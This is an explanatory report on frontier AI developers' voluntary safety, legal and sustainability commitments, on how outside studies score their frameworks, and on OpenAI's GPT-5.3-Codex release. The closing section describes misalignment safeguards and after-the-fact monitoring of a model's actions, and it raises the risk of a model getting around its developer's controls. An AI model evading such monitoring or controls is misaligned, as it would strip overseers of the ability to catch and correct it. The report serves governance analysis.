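# Security, legality and sustainability commitments by frontier AI developers, and how they are checked

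## What do frontier AI developers promise in public, and what makes a promise checkable?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, build artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 they have made many public commitments, most of them voluntary. A commitment is a statement that a company will do something, keep doing it or refrain from it. These commitments cover the theft and misuse of models, compliance with the law, the company's finances, and the effects of its data centres on nearby air and water.

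Developers' public promises differ a good deal in how much they constrain the company. If a company promises to publish a document by a certain date, it has either done so by then or not, whereas almost no event could contradict a promise to act responsibly.

### Four kinds of commitment

Some of the earliest joint promises by AI developers concern security. In July 2023 a group of AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the US government, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the third, they promise to spend on "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Security can also mean protecting users, whose conversations and personal data the company holds, and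 outsiders, who could be attacked with the model's help even if they have never used it. The same list touches on both, with general promises to advance privacy and protect children, and a promise of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for biological, chemical and cyber risks. A developer can secure its model without protecting outsiders, for example if it guards its weights perfectly but sells anyone access to a model that writes working malware.

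The closest the joint pledges come to a promise of legal compliance is a clause in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). This is narrower than a promise to obey the law, since it does not cover copyright, employment or data protection, and it requires nothing in a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised a safety standard for AI. It is broader in one respect, because it includes standards that an authority recognises but no statute makes binding.

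A commitment to economic viability is a statement that the company can keep paying for its work, either because revenue will cover its costs or because investors will cover the shortfall for long enough. The joint pledges contain no such promise from the companies. The closest wording is in the Paris Call, where governments accept a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, partly "to provide AI companies with legal certainty for their economic development". Companies address viability in forecasts to investors, share prospectuses and accounts. Viability affects the other commitments because a developer that runs out of money cannot keep paying the people who protect its model weights.

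The sustainability example is the third of the ten Dumfries House Principles, "AI must serve human beings and the environment", as listed in The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy talks, published the principles on 4 December 2026 after discussions with AI companies.

"Sustainable" can mean that the environment can bear an activity or that a business can afford to continue it. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, adds a political sense, citing a warning in the fuller Dumfries text that some data centres may not be sustainable "environmentally or politically". It is safest to use "sustainability" only for effects on the environment and "economic viability" for the ability to stay in business.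 A promise to help the environment through AI also differs from a promise to limit a company's own environmental impact. In the eighth White House commitment, the companies agree to support AI research on problems such as climate change, but a company could keep that promise in full while its own emissions doubled.

### Where companies make them

The form of a statement affects how much a reader can hold a company to. In a joint pledge, several companies, often with governments, agree on one text, so the wording has to be acceptable to the least willing of them. A safety framework is a company's own published document on how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. The sixth White House commitment, an early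 specification for such reports, calls for one with each significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, important limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

Legal filings include share prospectuses, reports to regulators and court papers. A false statement in one can bring liability, so lawyers choose the words, and the claims tend to be more modest and hedged with lists of risks. Blog posts and speeches are usually less guarded. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, as saying at the Dumfries launch that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". This could be read as committing OpenAI to hold back a model whose safety tests are running late, but Osborne did not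 say so, and a listener who wanted to know would have to look in the company's framework.

### The joint pledges from 2023 to 2026

Where the White House commitments of July 2023 mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the leading models of the time. The document gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of those leading models. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them a first step and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement.

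On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for that month's AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the sixteen companies that agreed to them, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. The companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold information if its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit of releasing it. Each company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing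 its risks and whether it follows its safety framework.

The Paris Call came two and a half years later. Before it, in September 2026, six companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In the Paris text, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The commitment on outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits no evaluators could probably comply without changing its practice. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, that the French safety group CeSIA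 thought it was too weak, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed.

Published copies of the Paris Call differ in their signatories and wording, so anyone checking whether a signatory has kept its commitments needs to know which copy they are using. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and says the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's page, dated a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification".

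The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation worked out the text with them in confidential talks. The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, and according to Thesis9 no body checks whether companies follow them. It is unclear whether any company has signed. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a five-page document with no list of signatories. In its own announcement, the foundation mentions only "participants" from these companies who contributed to the work, and its description deserves the most weight because it published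 the principles. Helping to draft the principles, or welcoming them at a reception, does not commit a company to following them.

### How a safety framework works

The companies that made commitments at Seoul promised procedures, which they set out in their frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its paper *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published by then. Most share a chain of reasoning that goes from a risk to a capability threshold, then to safeguards, and then to a decision.

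OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR compared, applies this chain to biological weapons. The risk is that someone without much training uses a model to make a known biological threat. OpenAI turns this into a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stated safeguards. A model counts as "High" if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with a basic technical background, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Without a fixed year, the bar would rise as other AI tools improved, and each new model could pass as only slightly more helpful than the last. OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level, the safeguards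 apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

Other companies set their thresholds differently. Meta's depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matches help available elsewhere may stay below them. Microsoft rates models qualitatively, from low to critical, and defends the lack of numbers as useful flexibility while the science is young. xAI uses numbers, which should make its framework easier to check, but the framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which does not commit the company to using them.

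METR also counted how many companies' frameworks include each element. All twelve companies describe measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not). Nine give conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to full elicitation, which means testing a model so as to bring out everything it can do. Weaker testing undermines a company's thresholds because it can leave a dangerous model rated below them. These counts don't measure whether companies have followed their frameworks.

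A threshold is also of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. The Seoul text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by requiring a company to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

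### Seven parts of a checkable commitment

The same demand applies to promises of every kind, including those with no capability threshold in them. A commitment is fully checkable if its wording answers seven questions:

1. Who acts?
2. What will they do?
3. What threshold separates keeping the promise from breaking it?
4. By when?
5. What evidence will show the result?
6. Who checks the evidence?
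7. What follows from a breach?

Real pledges tend to cover a few of these points well and omit the rest. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework specifies the companies, the act and the date, and the evidence is the document itself, so anyone can check it online. Ten of the sixteen signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with such frameworks. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai are missing. The remaining room for disagreement is over a specific question, which is what METR accepts as a framework.

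The White House promise on model weights has a clear actor and some fairly concrete acts, such as limiting access to people whose jobs require it, but it is weaker on the third question. The companies promise protection consistent with what they give their most valuable trade secrets, and an "appropriately secure environment" for the weights. The first standard depends on a company's own habits, so a firm that is careless with all its secrets can be equally careless with its weights and keep its word. The second is vague because the document does not define "appropriately".

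It is often hard to tell who is responsible for a commitment in the Paris Call. For example, "policy makers, researchers and developers" are together committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating models. If no framework exists in two years, each group could blame the other two.

None of these pledges, nor the Dumfries headings, sets a consequence for a company that breaks its word. Safety frameworks commit the company to adding safeguards or stopping if a model crosses a set threshold. But if the company sees this happen and releases the model anyway, it faces little beyond embarrassment under a voluntary framework.

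It may be unfair to hold a statement of values to this standard, since Ditchley's stated aim was never to prescribe a regulatory system. AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about how people want to live. Thesis9 argues, more practically, that published principles give campaigners and regulators something to point at later, for example if a company that welcomed them builds a system with no route to a human appeal. That seems right about the example, but it works because the right of appeal, listed among the "practical implications" beneath one of the principles, is specific enough for a company to violate. The broader headings offer much less to point at. The King wanted more than values, and ABC News' *King Charles III and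 tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes his hope for "more rapid and practical implementation".

### A worked example

The third Dumfries principle is headed "AI must serve human beings and the environment." The document gives practical implications for this heading too, and Faisal reports that it elsewhere counts energy, water and land among the costs that companies and society should share fairly. The test below applies only to the heading.

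The statement fails on nearly every count. Its grammatical subject is "AI", which cannot make or keep a promise, so it commits no company to anything. It names an act, "serve", but it is hard to think of an observation that would show AI not serving the environment. A company whose gas-fired data centre pollutes a valley can answer that the models running there help to design better batteries. The other five parts are missing.

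Here is a version of the environmental half that could fail a check. The companies, figures and dates in it are all invented:

> Northmere AI will use no more than 0.4 litres of fresh water per kilowatt-hour of electricity, averaged over calendar year 2028 and over all the data centres it owns or rents. By 31 March 2029 it will publish the water and electricity meter readings for each site. Calder Audit, which does no other work for Northmere, will inspect the meters and publish its own report. If the average exceeds 0.4 litres, Northmere will open no new data centre until its average for a full calendar year is at or below that figure.

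| Part | Principle 3, heading only | Invented version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | No company; the subject is "AI" | Northmere AI |
| What act | "Serve" | Limit fresh water use at all its data centres |
| Threshold | None | 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour |
| By when | None | Calendar year 2028, with figures out by 31 March 2029 |
| Evidence | None | Meter readings for each site |
| Who checks | Nobody | Calder Audit |
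| After a breach | Nothing | No new data centre until a full year meets the limit |

Suppose Northmere's sites use 2 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2028. The promise then allows 800 million litres of water. If the meters show 900 million, the average is 0.45 litres per kilowatt-hour and Northmere has broken its commitment. Anyone can confirm this by dividing the published water use by the published electricity use.

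To be this precise, the invented promise covers only fresh water and leaves out emissions, land and service to human beings. Its threshold is also a ratio, so if Northmere doubles its electricity use to 4 billion kilowatt-hours, it may draw 1.6 billion litres without breaking the promise, which does not help a town that shares the same river. A cap on total litres at each site would fix that, though Northmere would presumably like it less. Covering everything in the original eight words would take perhaps a dozen such promises, and it is far from clear that the companies that helped draft the heading would agree to all of them.

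## How do companies score when outsiders read their frameworks and disclosures?

The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul deal only with severe risks, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes as risks to public safety. The frameworks don't cover whether a company respects copyright, can pay its creditors or is draining a local river, so a framework's score doesn't measure these things, whoever gives it.

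### What the frameworks cover

The table shows where four companies' frameworks touch on security, legal compliance, finances and the environment. It follows the threats and common elements listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so it describes the main frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The legal row also includes two separate documents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
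|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Theft of model weights; cyberattacks made with the model | Theft of model weights; cyberattacks made with the model | Theft of model weights; cyberattacks made with the model | Theft of model weights; cyber weapons |
| Other severe risks | Biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | The same weapons; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models | The same weapons; loss of control |
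| Legal compliance | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | None listed | None listed |
| Finances | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Environment | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

On security, all four frameworks cover the theft of weights and attacks on outsiders. METR's lists of threats and common elements don't include users' conversations or personal data, so a company could probably follow its framework fully and still leak its customers' chats.

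The legal row covers only laws on severe AI risk, so a company could satisfy all of them and still lose a copyright case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic's counterpart to the Governance Framework dates from December 2025. Companies marked "None listed" may still be bound by SB 53, which applies to every large developer within its scope. Among the twelve frameworks that METR compared, Cohere's and NVIDIA's come closest to ordinary law, because they count unlawful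 discrimination among their risks.

The two rows are empty because of how companies build these documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, tracks "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". A data centre's water use and its owner's debt are not model capabilities. A reader can therefore use a framework to check claims about some kinds of security and about compliance with a few AI laws, but it contains nothing to score on economic viability or sustainability.

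### Grading twelve frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that METR compared, to see what each document commits its company to do.

They used 65 criteria from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the total score:

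- Risk identification is about how a company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has yet put on a list.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept and how it measures what it faces.
- Risk treatment is about safeguards.
- Risk governance is about who makes decisions and who checks on them.

One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. It could express this limit as economic damage for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons.

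Each framework received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It scored 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 10% if it only mentioned it, and 50% if it had a structured approach with important gaps. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers weighted the criteria within each group by their own view of what matters most.

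Anthropic's framework scored highest, averaging 34% across the four groups (26, 21, 41 and 49%). OpenAI followed with 33%, then G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median is 18%.

| Group of criteria | Highest company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
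| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it matched the best mark that any of the twelve companies received on each criterion, using the same weights. Stelling and colleagues calculated this to see what is possible now. They call their benchmark aspirational and acknowledge that low marks might show only that the field is young, since nuclear power had decades to develop its methods and AI companies have had a few years. To see how the calculation works, suppose two companies were marked on two equally weighted criteria, and one scored 80% and 10% while the other scored 10% and 80%. Each would average 45%, but a company that copied the better provision on each criterion would score 80%.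 With twelve companies and 65 criteria, the result is 54%, three times the median. Some company has already put each of those provisions in writing, so it is harder for the others to say that such wording is impossible.

The figure is probably a little too high. The researchers admit that reasonable people could disagree about individual marks, and taking the highest of twelve keeps the overgenerous ones and drops the harsh ones. The study also covers only what companies wrote, so it doesn't show that one company could carry out all these provisions together. But the gap between 18% and 54% is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error in the marking.

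Governance has the widest gap, at 55 percentage points. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. Other industries have long hired risk officers and auditors, and doing so requires no advance in AI research, so the youth of the field is a poor excuse for low governance scores. It is a better excuse in risk analysis, where even the combined best practices score only 39%.

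Every company scored poorly on a few criteria. None scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company does this, standards can fall for all of them without any company breaking its commitments.

SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third in the ranking. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

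### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. They looked for evidence of what the companies had done, whereas a framework describes what a company intends to do. Their evidence came from documents the companies had released by 31 December 2024.

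The eight commitments were too loose to score as written, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators covering secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company received 1 if its public documents showed that it met the indicator and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for a yes-or-no question, and the researchers blame much of it on the vague wording of the commitments.

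Each company's score is the percentage of the 30 indicators it met. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, meeting 25 indicators. Apple, which signed last, met four and scored 13.3%. The average score in the published version is 52%.

Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment divided into more indicators counts for more. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weights only three, so a company that failed all three could still score 90%. A longer version of the paper also gives each company's average across the eight commitments, counting each equally. By that method, OpenAI scores 85%, slightly more than before, and the group average falls to 49%. Neither method is wrong, but a difference of a few points between two companies means little if it could result from the choice of method.

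Companies averaged 17% on the security of model weights, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon each met one, which gives 8 marks out of a possible 48 across the 16 companies, or 16.7%. The longer copy also contains an average of 22.9% for the same commitment. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which has all three marks in the detailed results but is listed elsewhere among the eleven companies with none. Counting Palantir's marks gives 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and one company can change the average by six points because there are so few indicators.

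### What a zero and a full score can mean

Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised the White House that they would publish proof of compliance. A score of zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but count silence as failure because the commitments were prominent and public, and because the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also thought this fair, since each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

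The argument works well for most of the commitments. A company that supports training for workers or pays outsiders to report flaws has good reason to say so, and a reward for reporting flaws only works if people know about it. The argument works less well for model weights, where a full description of the defences could help a thief. The authors reply that at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without harm. That seems right for basic facts, such as whether an insider-threat programme exists, but less so for anything detailed enough to show that the programme works. The 17% is therefore good evidence that companies say little about protecting their weights, but poor evidence of how easily someone could steal them.

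An omission means something different in the SaferAI study, which assesses the document itself. If a framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, outsiders have no limit to hold the company to, whatever its staff do in private. Stelling and colleagues chose practices that they think companies ought to document publicly, and they interpret a low score as a sign that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They accept that a careful company with a sparse framework will score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework.

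High scores, by contrast, can overstate how careful a company is. Under the White House scoring, a company that followed all three practices on model weights but published nothing would get 0 out of 3, while one that published a page describing all three but followed none would get 3 out of 3. Neither study included inspections or interviews with security staff. Stelling and colleagues would also credit a company for setting capability thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if it then chose an incompetent auditor.

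Companies could earn some marks in the White House study by doing very little. Fourteen received full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All sixteen were credited with joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta received its mark for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the authors point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them.

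The researchers were stricter about companies' claims to have kept a commitment. Salesforce cited its reward programme for reporting security flaws, but received no mark because it hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public descriptions of its models as sharing information with others in the field, but the researchers disagreed because they wanted something beyond public disclosure. The scores therefore depend on the researchers' judgment of whether the facts supplied by a company amount to keeping its promise.

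Asking companies directly can reduce the problem of silence. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven companies to sign about their commitments, and six replied. Companies can also volunteer the information, as Anthropic does on a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments next to what the company says it has done about it. Wang and colleagues praise this page and suggest that signatories publish a report within six months of making a commitment. Such reports would make it much harder to explain a score of zero as an oversight, though readers would still have to rely on the company's own account.

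### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, bases its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on public documents and a company questionnaire. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators. Five companies answered its 35 questions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

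Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded companies from A+ to F in six areas, such as safety frameworks, risk assessment and current harms. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where C is 2.0 and F is 0, averaged them within each area and then averaged the six results.

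Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta received a D+ (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on plans for keeping much more capable AI under control.

For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework. Reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind has the authority to act on a safety concern. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to stop on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, had replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending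 on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

Anthropic still has the highest grade for its framework, although one reviewer thought that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers graded what remained of the framework, and still found more detailed thresholds and outside review in it than in the others. For a reader who cares whether promises last, the change between versions matters as well as the grade.

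In one area, current harms, the index's reviewers looked beyond company documents to results from standard tests of how models behave and a record of reported incidents. They also considered user privacy, which the companies' frameworks largely leave out. But the institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are true. It says its measures miss some harms, including harm to the environment.

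The institute's own views also affect the result. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company completed the institute's questionnaire. A company could do neither and still run its models safely. The institute openly wants binding rules. When it published the previous edition, its president, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards", The American Bazaar reported. The reviewers are independent, and the institute says it chose them for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between B and D. Stelling and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, published the reasons for every mark, so their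 marks are easier to dispute.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model that other products can build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores thirteen developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, from the data and computing power behind a model to its use after release. The index measures disclosure itself, so a developer's silence counts directly rather than as uncertain evidence of something else.

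Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) found an average transparency score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The researchers scored the main models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which have since had several successors.

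The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* explains that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 for the first time. They also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Harder questions and less open newcomers could account for some of the fall. Newcomers cannot explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but the new questions might explain part of it. Scoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators would show how much the new questions lowered scores.

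IBM's result shows that a company can score well on openness and poorly on other measures. The company is missing from METR's list of frameworks, and Wang and colleagues gave it zero for the security of model weights. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, are much more transparent than the other nine. On average, they received about five times as many points for transparency about what goes into a model. This may help a customer choose between suppliers, but it doesn't establish that the more open supplier has the safer model.

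This index is also the only one of the four assessments that directly covers a company's own environmental impact. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) lists environmental impact and training data among the important matters on which companies are opaque. A company can disclose its energy use in full and still use a great deal.

### Why one company gets 83% and 33%

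The scores of the leading companies differ enormously from one assessment to another.

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
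| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because the two studies apply different standards. The White House text asks for fairly modest things, and a company gets full credit once its documents show that it has met the minimum. Stelling and colleagues compare frameworks with practice in industries where accidents have killed people, and they give 25% for the first signs of a plan. A score in one study therefore doesn't indicate how a company would score in the other, and a company that quotes only its higher score is truthfully reporting its result against the lower standard.

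The order of the companies is easier to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic lead in all three columns, but the order below them depends on what the researchers looked at. Meta is just ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a disaster might happen, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index, which also considers research and testing.

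The agreement about the top companies is also weaker evidence than it would be if it came from three independent studies. The Future of Life Institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks, but it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Rishi Bommasani is an author of both. More importantly, all four assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a convincing but false account of a company's safeguards could raise its score in any of them.

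## Do developers follow their own frameworks when they release a model?

Outsiders can check whether a company followed its framework when it released a model, without special access. They first find the clause that says what the company will do and the condition that triggers it. Then they read the model's system card to see whether the model met that condition and which safeguards the company put in place. If the card leaves a gap, they ask the company and compare its answer with the framework's wording on the day of release. The main weakness is that the company supplies both the test results and the description of the safeguards.

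The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has checked several releases in this way. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, sorts its cases by what the company did with its commitment. A company can reinterpret the commitment by arguing that it never covered the case, ignore it and release the model anyway, or rewrite it so that the company's actions comply. Outsiders can test a reinterpretation against the original wording, but after a rewrite there is no breach to find, so they can only judge the company's reasons.

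### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment clause

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). But the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached "High" and would treat it as "High" because it could not rule this out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. One test simulates attacks on computer networks and counts a scenario as solved if at least one of 16 attempts works. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

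The rating triggers safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The dispute is about how the columns relate to each other in the framework's table row for "High" cybersecurity capability.

| Column | Content for "High" cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
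| Associated risk | More and larger cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's own controls and so weaken its hold on every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, and internal deployment means use by the company's own staff. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. The disputed clause calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and refers to an appendix for examples.

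OpenAI devoted much of the system card to safeguards against misuse. It also described a safeguard against misalignment, a system started five months earlier that monitors how its staff use Codex models. OpenAI wrote that because this system reviews a model's actions only afterwards, it does not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". Under the framework, a Safeguards Report is the document in which the company argues that its safeguards are sufficient. If the clause applied, then by OpenAI's own account this monitoring did not satisfy it.

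OpenAI answered that the clause did not apply. In a note in the same card, it said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when "High" cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and that it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

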